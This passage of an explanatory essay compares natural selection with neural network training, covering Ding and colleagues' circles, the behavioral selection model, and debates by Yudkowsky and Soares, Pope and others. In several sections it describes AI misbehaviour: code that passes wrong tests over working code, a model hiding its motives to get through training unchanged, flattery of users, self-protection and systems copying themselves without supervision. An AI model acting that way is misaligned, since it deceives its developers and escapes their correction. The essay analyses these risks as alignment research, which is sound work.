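With one hidden unit, the weak mode grows until the two strengths add up to 1, and then it shrinks towards zero. The modes' shares of the total follow the replicator equation at twice the usual speed, with s as fitness. With two hidden units, the strong mode never shrinks, but its share climbs to about 96% and then falls to 75% as the weak mode catches up.

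Saxe and colleagues describe the general case. If a network has two hidden units and the task has four modes, training could in principle settle on any of six pairs of modes, but only the pair made up of the two strongest modes is stable.

Modes are completely independent only if training starts from weights that already line up with them. In simulations from small random weights, the modes interfered with and delayed one another, but the learning curves stayed close to the formula. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a six-layer linear network learned in sudden jumps, each of which made another mode available to it.

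The modes look independent only if one tracks the right combinations of weights. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output should equal twice its own input plus the other input. The two modes are the sum of the inputs, with a strength of 3, and their difference, with a strength of 1. In the same training run, the link from the first input to the second output rises to about 1.37 and then falls back to 1, while the link from the first input to the first output keeps rising to 2. This looks like one link displacing the other.

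### Circles that survive and circles that disappear

Researchers understand only a few tasks well enough to list the parts of a real network that solves them. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) uses one of these tasks, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59 (40 + 30 gives 11). Networks solve it by arranging the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. There are 29 ways to do this. In one of them, consecutive numbers sit next to each other, and in the others they are further apart.

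A network starts with random weights, which contain a little of all 29 circles. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each circle, which they call its signal, throughout training. Usually three to five circles survived, and the signals of the rest decayed almost to zero.

They repeated training 50 times from each of ten sets of starting values. Circles with stronger initial signals survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. They also changed the initial signal of a single circle by hand. The circle almost always survived when its signal was set far above the average, and rarely survived when it was set far below. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the initial signal itself affects survival.

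Ding and colleagues call initial signal a measure of fitness, but in a population it would correspond to a type's abundance. Abundance helps a type even without differences in fitness, since a neutral gene carried by 10% of a population has a 10% chance of taking over. Their other measure, how much a signal changes in the first few steps, is closer to fitness, though it is a total change rather than a growth rate per unit of signal. A classifier that used both measures predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. This is a modest result unless the researchers balanced the numbers of surviving and disappearing circles, because if four of the 29 circles survive, always predicting disappearance is right 86% of the time.

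They first tried to describe the signals with Lotka–Volterra equations, which multiply the signals of each pair of circles. These matched the measured changes almost perfectly, but they had so many adjustable terms that predictions over many steps soon went wrong. A simpler linear equation worked better:

dxᵢ/dt = Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i, Aᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on it, and bᵢ is a constant. Some pairs of circles hindered each other, and others helped each other.

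The replicator equation cannot revive a type whose share is zero, but in the linear equation other circles or the constant can raise a signal from zero. This also happened in training. When Ding and colleagues removed all but the strongest circle from the starting weights, the network rebuilt others and ended with four.

A circle's usefulness also depends on which other circles are present, as a gene's fitness can depend on the rest of the genome. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the sums. With two circles it still made large errors, and with three it made almost none.

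The resource the circles compete for is less obvious than in the linear network. More circles survived when each number had a longer list of weights, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources. They compare weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to a scarcity of resources. Without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed on sums it had not seen. With it, fewer survived and the network "grokked", meaning it learned to handle new sums, often long after it had fitted the training examples.

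Weight decay can make one part of a network displace another, or it can leave both active. Suppose two circuits, meaning groups of weights that together perform some function, both push the network towards the right answer. Their combined push must reach 1, and training settles on the weights that achieve this with the smallest sum of squares. Circuit A pushes twice as hard as circuit B for the same weights. If each circuit is a single weight, training settles on 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A supplies 80% of the push. If each circuit is two weights multiplied together, training settles on using only A. Weight decay would likewise favour a circuit that calculates sums over one that memorises them, if calculating needs smaller weights, but whether the memorising circuit disappears altogether depends on how the two are built.

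Engineers can also make neurons compete by design. In *Pruning as Evolution*, Shah and Khan (2026) gave each neuron in a small image classifier a "population mass" that multiplies its weights, and made the masses follow selection dynamics modelled on the replicator equation. They describe neurons whose mass falls to zero as extinct, but to produce smaller networks they removed a fixed fraction of neurons after training. All versions of the network reached about 98% accuracy before this removal. Removing 35% of the neurons reduced accuracy to about 95.5%, and removing half reduced it to about 88%. The experiment shows that selection dynamics can run alongside gradient descent, but not that neurons in an ordinary network compete in this way.

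### Patterns of behaviour as the thing selected

In reinforcement learning, parts of a network can be defined by the behaviour they produce. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a model to answer as Alice or Bob, and they regard their results as a special case of Mallen and Shlegeris's "behavioral selection model" (2025).

The units in this model are cognitive patterns, which are any computations in the network that affect what it does, perhaps only in some situations. One example is a habit of checking code against the tests before submitting it. A pattern's influence is how much the network's choices would change without it, and selection favours a pattern when the behaviour it causes increases its influence. A researcher estimates a pattern's fitness by drawing a causal diagram from the pattern's actions, through test results and rewards, to its influence on the finished system.

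Suppose a program that writes code contains two patterns of behaviour. One produces code that works, and the other produces code that passes the tests. They produce the same code in 95% of tasks, but in the other 5% the test is wrong and only the second pattern is rewarded, so their average rewards are 0.95 and 1. Under the multiplicative-weights rule with a learning rate of 1, the test-passing pattern would grow from 1% of the program's behaviour to 60% in 100 steps. It has higher fitness under these tests, even though the developers wanted working code.

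Different motives can have the same fitness. A program that wants reward for its own sake will earn as much as one with a long-term goal that treats reward as a way to get through training unchanged. A patchwork of habits that happens to fit the training tasks could do as well. Since all three behave identically in training, selection on behaviour cannot favour one over another. The outcome depends on what the network contained beforehand and on factors such as how simple each motive is to represent.

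A 2026 clarification of the model emphasised that the difference matters because the three could behave very differently once circumstances change. It also acknowledged that the model omits two important possibilities. A capable AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them, and ideas might spread between copies of an AI after training, for example through shared notes.

One difficulty with treating cognitive patterns as units of selection is that the definition covers any behaviour, because a network can always be described as having a separate motive for each situation. The model can predict how a pattern will fare once someone has picked it out, but it can't determine which patterns to pick out.

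Another problem is that influence measured by removal does not add up to a single total, as the shares in the replicator equation must. Suppose either of two circuits is enough to make a model refuse a request. Removing one has no effect, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both stops the refusal.

Third, the order of events can matter. An early penalty for an obvious way of cheating may keep a model from ever trying a subtler one that would have earned a high reward. Training then can't reinforce the subtler cheat, just as selection can't favor a type that is missing from a population.

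Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows how much the starting mixture matters. Their model contained three characters, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the starting mixture. Training on 2025 questions should favour the last two characters equally, since both answer them. Afterwards, the 2025 character produced 81% of the replies. It would have produced 75% if the 2024 character had vanished and the other two had kept their ratio of 15 to 5. The plain policy gradient favours the more common of two equally good types, which would push the figure above 75%, but the gap is too small to test this. Further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 character to 96%. No character answered questions from 2027, and the model's accuracy on them stayed at zero.

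The group Geodesic also used a simple mathematical model to show this "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first influence which one it ends up with.

### When the types themselves learn

In the replicator equation, a type's fitness can change as the population changes, but the type itself stays the same. Patterns in a network, however, improve with practice. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a toy model to study how this affects selection. In the toy model, a network attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get a reward or by simply working on the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves faster the more often the network uses that approach.

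Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. If those success rates stayed fixed, reasoning about reward would slowly take over. But the model uses its ordinary approach in the other 99% of attempts, so that approach improves faster. If every logit follows the gradient of expected reward, the ordinary approach also reaches 80% after about 6.6 units of time, which removes the advantage of reasoning about reward. By then, reasoning about reward has risen only from 1% to 1.01% of attempts.

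Now suppose the model trains on 100 different tasks, and reasoning about reward carries over from each task to all the others while ordinary skill does not. Reasoning about reward is then reinforced 100 times as strongly and makes up more than half of all attempts within five units of time.

The post's main prediction is therefore that the rarer a general strategy is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to win. In the simulations, the two quantities form a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The post proposes experiments to test this prediction on real language models. It describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve performance when the model reasons about reward.

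The rule has no direct counterpart in a simple population of genes, because an allele does not become more effective by becoming common. The rule also changes what counts as a unit. A strategy that carries over between tasks succeeds as one unit across all of them, while a skill that does not carry over amounts to 100 separate units.

### Coalitions of circuits

Some alignment researchers argued in 2026 that circuits might form coalitions, as genes did in cells and bodies. They reasoned from the limits of selection on organisms. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs fitness differences much smaller than about 1 in 1,000, so a gene that spreads within its host but lowers the host's fitness by 0.0005 can persist. In a population of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.0001, so selection would tend to remove the gene. On this account, organisms tolerate less conflict among their parts when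 selection can act more precisely on the whole organism.

Applied to a network, the idea would mean that circuits can keep behaviors that slightly harm performance, as long as the harm is too small for training to detect. Its proponents call this a metaphor and say they have not yet worked out the mathematics for neural networks.

The main gap in the analogy is that the threshold in biology depends on the number of organisms, and a training run has one network. SGD is noisy too, but a weight that drifts the wrong way can always come back, whereas chance may eliminate a slightly better gene from a finite population for good before its advantage adds up. Suppose a weight has a slope of 0.001 and random noise of 1 at each step. The steady movement overtakes the random movement after about a million steps, so in a long enough run even a very small harm can outweigh the noise.

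Coalitions also require members that could once reproduce on their own. The bacteria that became parts of complex cells once did, but no circuit ever has, so circuits have no independent reproduction to lose.

### Comparing the candidates

To judge whether something could be a unit of selection, it helps to ask whether we can say where it begins and ends, whether several variants exist at the same time, whether each has its own fitness, and whether successful variants pass on their features.

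| Candidate | Boundaries | Variation | Fitness of its own | Heredity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Clear in the program | Weights differ, but do different jobs | No, because its slope depends on other weights | Persists from step to step |
| Circuit | Clear for a few well-understood tasks | Yes, if several can do the same job | Partly, because it depends on other circuits | Persists from step to step |
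| Cognitive pattern | Clear if experimenters built it in | Yes, if behaviour varies between attempts | The reward for the behaviour it causes | Successful patterns shape more of later behaviour |
| Whole network | Clear | None within a single run | Its loss or average reward | Persists, and developers can copy it |

Individual weights are the weakest candidates. In a linear network, we can mix the hidden units together and adjust the next layer to compensate, without changing any output. A mode carried by a single weight of 1 might then be spread over two weights of 0.71 each. Under plain gradient descent, both versions give the same outputs at every step, so we can't tell from the network's behaviour which weights are the real parts. This freedom mostly disappears when each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to its result, which makes a single neuron a better candidate than a single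 weight.

Whole networks are units of selection when developers train several versions and discard some. The behavioral selection model includes this selection among networks, which can work against selection inside each run. A network that always pursues reward does well in training, but if its developers truthfully offer it a high reward for doing something harmful and it accepts, they may discard it. Training and testing then favour different behaviour, much as selection among hereditary particles and selection among moulds favoured different particles in Lewontin's *Aspergillus*. This example has two real levels of selection only because there are several networks.

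Circles come closer to meeting the conditions within a single run. They exist side by side, differ in ways that affect whether they last, and carry over from one step to the next. This is close to what Papale requires for weak selection, which doesn't need reproduction, but it is not enough for Lewontin, because circles have no offspring. The case for circles also depends on Ding and colleagues having looked for them in the right coordinates. When they used a standard method that finds the directions in which the data vary most, the circles matched only loosely. For most tasks, nobody knows what the equivalent of a circle would be.

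Cognitive patterns have the clearest fitness, since each piece of behaviour earns a reward. Showing that a pattern is one unit is harder and requires an experiment. In the Alice and Bob experiment, training on A questions alone also changed the answers to B questions, so training had selected whole characters rather than separate habits for the two kinds of question.

In a variation on this experiment, the two characters had no names. One reasoned in English and answered A questions, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered B questions. After training on B questions, the model always reasoned in Chinese on B questions. On A questions, it sometimes went back to English and occasionally answered correctly. The character's traits had partly separated, so in this case the boundary of the unit was a matter of degree.

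## Which arguments about units of selection carry over to trained networks

People have applied several biological arguments about units of selection to neural networks. Each argument has premises about copying, competition or inheritance, and it carries over only if training meets those premises or they follow from an equation that describes both natural selection and training.

### Group selection with one weight vector

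Group selection can spread altruism only if there are several groups and those with more altruists contribute more to the next generation.

Frank finds a parallel to group selection in the look-ahead optimizer, a training method with two loops. The optimizer copies a set of "slow" weights, and the inner loop updates the copy with several steps of SGD or Adam. The outer loop then moves the slow weights part of the way towards the updated copy, and the cycle repeats from the new slow weights. Frank treats the inner steps as change within a group and says the outer step plays the role of "between-group selection and transmission".

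In the one-weight model, suppose the slow weight is 1.0 and the inner loop takes five steps on the full dataset with a learning rate of 0.1. The working copy reaches 1.90. If the outer loop moves the slow weight halfway to the working copy, the new slow weight is 1.45.

There is only one group here, with one member, so the two-level Price equation gives zero covariance both between and within groups, and the whole rise of 0.45 counts as transmission. Treating the slow and fast weights as two competing types doesn't introduce selection either, because the new weight takes half its value from each, whatever their losses. If unlucky mini-batches had sent the fast weight to 0.6, further from the best value of 2.33, the program would still have moved the slow weight to 0.8.

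Frank extends the two-level Price equation from populations to nested learning loops by dropping the averages and choosing the remaining quantities in some other way. The algebra permits this, but the change removes the groups and the conflict that made group selection interesting. Both loops minimize the same loss, so nothing in the optimizer corresponds to an altruist who loses within the group while the group gains. Both cases have a fast process nested in a slow one, but the Price equation is a bookkeeping identity, so applying it doesn't create the missing groups.

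Frank gives two other examples. One is stochastic weight averaging, which trains a network and then averages the weights from several later points in the run. A noisy run tends to spend more time in flat regions of the loss, so those regions count for more in the average. This is a little like a common type dominating a population average. But the method gives each saved set of weights an equal share regardless of its loss, so if the program saves weights of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6, each counts for a third, even though 2.3 has the lowest loss.

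The other example, the deep Q-network, does involve copying. The program trains one network to estimate the value of actions, using a second, fixed network to help set the targets. At scheduled intervals, it overwrites the fixed network with the trained one. Frank compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. But there is only one candidate to copy, and the program copies it regardless of how well it has done.

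### Parts that spread at their host's expense

In animals with two parents, each of the two versions of a gene normally reaches half of the sperm or eggs. Some versions break this rule, and biologists call this meiotic drive. The *t* haplotype in mice, a block of genes that are inherited together, disables sperm that lack it. Most of a male carrier's offspring therefore inherit it, although it can seriously harm its carriers.

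Suppose carriers of a rare driving gene pass it to 90% of their offspring but have 1.4 offspring on average, where other animals have 2. Each copy then leaves 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 copies, so the gene becomes 26% more common every generation even though its carriers have 30% fewer offspring. If carriers passed it to only half of their offspring, each copy would leave 0.7 copies and the gene would die out.

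Some AI safety researchers suspect that parts of a network could persist in a similar way, even if this makes the loss worse. The biological argument requires a part that makes copies, a rival that it displaces, and a copying rate that can diverge from its host's success. Replicator equations like those for the circles and modes can describe one part displacing another, but they don't show whether the winner can be bad for the network.

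Under SGD, the growth of a part of the network is tied to the loss much more tightly than a gene's spread is tied to its host's fitness. Each weight moves downhill by the learning rate times its own slope. For a small step on the full dataset, this movement changes the loss by minus the learning rate times the square of the slope. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, weights with slopes of 3 and 4 lower the loss by 0.09 and 0.16. A square cannot be negative, so no weight moves in a direction that raises the loss, whereas the driving gene spreads even though it harms its host.

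Mini-batch noise, large steps and momentum can all push a weight the wrong way for a while. This makes training less accurate, but it doesn't give any part of the network a reliable way to benefit by making the whole network perform worse.

SGD can leave a harmful part of a network in place. Suppose a unit's output is stuck at its maximum, and the network would do better if the unit switched off. If small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, the gradients for those weights are zero and SGD doesn't change them. The unit persists without spreading, like a harmful trait that no available mutation improves.

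In reinforcement learning, a habit's survival depends somewhat less on performance, because a habit can last by keeping the network from trying a better action. Training can still weaken the habit if it earns less reward than another action the network does try, whereas a driving gene's transmission advantage does not depend on its host's performance at all.

The conflict between parts of a network would be real if they were trained on different losses. A similar conflict occurs in plants that make both seeds and pollen. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, are usually inherited only through seeds, while genes in the nucleus are inherited through both. Some mitochondrial variants stop the plant from making pollen, which does not reduce the mitochondria's own transmission and may free resources for seeds.

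For a numerical counterpart, suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, and the program trains one weight to bring the sum to 1 and the other to bring it to 3. The sum settles at 2, but the first weight keeps falling and the second keeps rising at the same rate. Engineers deliberately set up this kind of conflict in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. Ordinary training gives every weight the same loss, so it lacks the conflicting objectives that the argument depends on.

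One can call genes selfish even where there is no such conflict. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, write that one could say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly cute dogs. They call this description "not strictly wrong" but misleading, because the breeders' taste for floppy ears already explains the result. Similarly, calling a circuit selfish adds nothing if the slope of the loss with respect to that circuit explains why it grew.

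### Human evolution as a warning about training

The most influential argument carried over from natural selection to trained networks concerns motives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people don't make that their goal, and that training will likewise produce AI systems that don't pursue what their developers trained them for. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, uses squirrels to explain why this happens. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, but they didn't need to understand winter to have the urge to hide nuts, and an urge was much easier to evolve than a plan. Beavers, similarly, plug holes when they hear running water and ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

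People's taste for sugar was a good stand-in for seeking nourishment until factories could produce sweets that harm the people who eat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect networks to pick up similar stand-ins in training, and suggest that chatbots that flatter their users already have. Training rewarded answers that people liked, and flattery was one way to make an answer likable.

The argument from the gap between human motives and genetic fitness carries over to trained networks only if SGD shares whatever feature of natural selection produced that gap. The limit equivalence, in which small blind mutations follow the gradient on average, doesn't establish this, because it describes the direction in which a genome or weight vector moves and not the motives that result. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* relies on that limit to recommend thinking of training as evolution,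 but presents this as a useful analogy that something better will eventually replace.

One reply, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether evolution had genetic fitness as a goal at all. Its example is a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of the pale version of a gene, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths with two copies, 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none. The pale version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%, so it has the higher fitness. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly that selection favoured the pale version.

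On this view, human evolution favoured a long and changing list of traits, including sexual desire and care for children, and most people still have them. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures keeps the selection criterion fixed, so the network should be more likely than a human to keep doing what it was selected to do. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity abandoned the goal evolution gave it, but a weaker answer to the sugar example, where selection for nourishment produced a desire for sugar, which went along with it.

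### Selective breeding as the closer comparison

Training resembles selective breeding more than wild evolution in that people decide what to reward. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding, but have also produced vicious fighting dogs. Domestication in their sense means that people control reproduction, which doesn't guarantee safety.

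*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal as they became smarter than us. She thinks the prospects are better for networks, because developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want, while nobody could breed an animal that speaks perfect English.

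Doomimir replies with examples of breeding programmes that had unintended results. When experimenters selected for small insect populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

The group selection argument does apply to laying hens. Suppose four hens in a coop would each lay 200 eggs a year, but one bullies the others, so she lays 220 and they lay 180 each. The coop's total falls from 800 to 760. A breeder who picks the best individual layers will choose the bully, while a breeder who compares whole coops will avoid her.

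Simplicia answers that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. That seems fair for the hens, but it is less reassuring for a network whose developers are choosing among millions of possible behaviours at once. The analogy between breeding and training is also imperfect, because both apply a fixed criterion but SGD doesn't choose among variants as breeders do.

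### What evolution shaped

Another reply, from Pope (2023) in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that evolution selects genomes, while a person's adult knowledge and motives come from a lifetime of learning that starts over at each birth. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Evolution changes the gene pool slightly in that time, and death erases what the brain learned, except for what culture passes on.

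Pope mainly argues against the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which let people keep some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation. If only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would still change about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable amount of discarded learning to recover, since they already spend most of their computation on one large training run.

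The same point affects the argument about motives. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs on different data, not one system that trained in one environment and then moved to another. A person who grows up among sweet shops learns from that environment, so it is unsurprising that modern humans turned out differently from ancestral ones.

The comparison with a network therefore depends on what the weights correspond to.

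| In human evolution | If weights are like a genome | If weights are like an adult brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection among genomes | SGD | Developers' choice of architecture and settings |
| Learning in one lifetime | Learning within one conversation | SGD |
| The adult | The model late in a conversation | The trained network |

The limit equivalence belongs in the middle column because it matches SGD with selection on an inherited genome. The warning about human motives mostly belongs in the right-hand column because it compares a trained network with an adult who has desires. Proving that SGD matches selection on a genome is not evidence that a trained network resembles such an adult.

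Pope's reply is strong against the simple version of the analogy, but it could weaken if AI systems did more of their learning during use. A language model already adapts to the text in a conversation and loses what it learned when the conversation ends, which looks more like learning within a lifetime. Even then, the analogy would still be poor, because a language model's weights hold far more finished knowledge and behaviour than a genome does.

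Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page on the book's website, emphasises how little a genome can hold. Its three billion letters store about 750 megabytes, and selection can add only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch. Critics usually find such differences reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the narrow genome is one reason people can be truly kind, because genes that build real friends were a compact way to build people who seem friendly. A network has room for a vast number of friendly phrases with no friendliness behind them. This is speculative, as is the rest of their account of how friendship evolved, but it shows that the differences are not all reassuring.

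### The version that needs no evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that any method of growing a mind is likely to run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. Their argument here relies only on the fact that training scores behaviour, so it doesn't need an equivalence with natural selection. Networks that behave alike on the training examples can behave differently elsewhere, so a good score doesn't determine what a network will do in new situations.

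Suppose a network with two weights has to predict how people rate an answer. One input is 1 if the answer helped the user and 0 if it didn't, and the other is 1 if the user liked the answer and 0 otherwise. In the training data the two inputs always agree, and the right output is 1 when both are 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

| Starting weights (helped, liked) | Weights after training | Score for an answer that only pleased |
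| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 |

SGD always changes the two weights by the same amount because their inputs are identical. All three networks have zero loss, but they differ on flattery. But someone who knew the starting weights could have predicted each result. The example therefore supports the claim that a loss doesn't fully determine behaviour, but not that the behaviour will be strange or unpredictable.

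Doomimir and Simplicia mainly disagree about that further claim. Even Doomimir accepts that the shortest program for modular arithmetic (sums where only a remainder counts) on numbers up to a googol would probably work on larger numbers too. Simplicia thinks networks are biased towards simple functions in much the same way, and that developers can learn which training data lead to which behaviour. Doomimir thinks a system with general intelligence will have far too many ways to look right for that to work. Human evolution can't settle this, since it happened once and nobody can rerun it with a different ancestral diet.

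Experiments on networks give more direct evidence, because researchers can control a network's starting point and retrain it. Barzdukas and colleagues' 2026 experiments with characters partly support both sides. Training on A questions alone changed the model's answers to B questions, so it affected behaviour that the reward never measured. In the experiment with years, two characters fitted the training equally well, and the one more common at the start produced most of the replies.

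Someone who knew the starting mixture could have predicted the direction of both results. But the researchers had created that mixture themselves, while developers of a large model have no list of the characters or habits it contains. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that training will affect untested behaviour in patterned ways, but they don't show that developers can yet predict those patterns.

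### Training that copies and competes

The premises about copying and competition hold in population-based training, which replaces weak networks with clones of strong ones between rounds of SGD. The networks usually have different settings, and the program may slightly alter a clone's settings.

Suppose three copies of the one-weight model start with a weight of 1.0 and learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, and each takes five steps on the full dataset. The program then replaces the worst model with a copy of the best.

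| Learning rate | Weight after five steps | Copies in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.32 | 2 |

The gradient steps raise the average weight from 1.0 to 1.78, and copying raises it to 2.18. The Price equation, applied to the copying step alone, gives a selection term of 0.40 and no transmission term. Selection among networks also accounts for all of the rise in the average learning rate, from 0.14 to 0.23, because SGD never adjusts the learning rate.

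Biologists' reasoning about the unit of selection now applies to whole networks. The program copies a winning network's flaws along with its strengths. A network that learns slowly at first may be replaced before it overtakes the others, because the program selects only on scores so far. If all the networks are equally good but the program keeps replacing some at random, every survivor will eventually descend from one ancestor, as in genetic drift.

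Meiotic drive still has no counterpart, because the program copies each network whole, so no part is copied more often than another. If the program instead assembled new networks from parts of several old ones, a part that did well on the test for copying parts could spread even if the assembled networks got worse. Group selection only requires dividing the population into groups. Frank mentions evolutionary algorithms that do this, modeled on biology, and the hens' problem can arise in them. An agent that scores well by hindering its teammates will spread if the program copies the best individuals, but not if it copies the best teams.

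A program can also pass on a network's starting point and discard what it learned, which is closer to human inheritance. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how much this kind of learning can help a search. In Frank's simplified version, a genome is a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings succeeds. Without learning, evolution has no slope to follow, because a string with 19 correct bits does no better than one with 10. But if each individual gets 100 attempts in its lifetime, and each attempt flips each inherited bit with a 10% chance, an individual born one bit away from the target succeeds 74% of the time, one born two bits away 14%, and one born three bits away less than 2%. Learning therefore gives selection a slope, although no individual passes on what it learned.

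### Competition among AI systems

Copying and competition also occur outside training, among the AI systems that companies build and sell. In 2023 the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks argued that these systems meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection will therefore make them selfish and eager for power. His argument requires selection among competing lineages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a looser idea of selection, under which gradient descent is the most salient selection pressure on today's strongest systems.

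Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. They argue that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and that selfishness typically results only when nobody is choosing. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and they consider AI development a marginal case because companies borrow one another's ideas, which blurs the lines of descent, and because engineers redesign systems in large steps. The most important difference is that people decide which systems to build and release.

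One objection is that a clever system could see what its developers were selecting for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, which is what the objection should explain. Their answer counters the claim that selection creates the selfishness. It doesn't rule out that training produces an unwanted motive by accident, as the two-weight network acquired a preference for pleasing people, and that selection then fails to remove it. It also doesn't address the separate argument that a system would protect itself because survival helps with almost any goal. Boudry considers that argument weaker than the evolutionary one, and Quillette's *why ai is not about to go feral* (2026) says it rests on "contested assumptions" about how thinking and motivation are connected.

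*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Boudry and Friederich and predicts that AI will have no desire for domination, because people select it for usefulness. It considers submissiveness and flattery the likely result, with the danger that AI confirms people's delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this flattery as an early sign that training misses its target. Both can be right, since users reward flattery and it can still harm them. But selection for usefulness shows only which behaviour people favour, while the dispute is about which motives come with that behaviour.

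The premises of Hendrycks's argument would hold fully if AI systems "went feral", in Boudry and Friederich's phrase, and copied themselves without supervision while competing for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous. A system that deliberately redesigned itself would be a different case, because its foresight would guide the changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that such systems might have little in common with their parents after one generation, which would weaken the heredity that biological models assume. At first, people would also still decide which lineages received computing power.

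Human control favours helpful systems only if people target their support accurately. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations in which helping humans slows an AI's own reproduction, but humans can repair the systems they favour or give them extra resources. Below a minimum accuracy in targeting this support, selection favours zero alignment. For example, suppose that being helpful lowers a lineage's growth by 0.1 and human support raises it by 0.3. If people direct their support to a helpful system rather than an unhelpful one 80% of the time, helpful lineages gain 0.24 from it and unhelpful ones gain 0.06. The difference of 0.18 exceeds the 0.1 that helpful lineages lose. At 60% accuracy the difference is only 0.06, so the unhelpful lineages grow faster.
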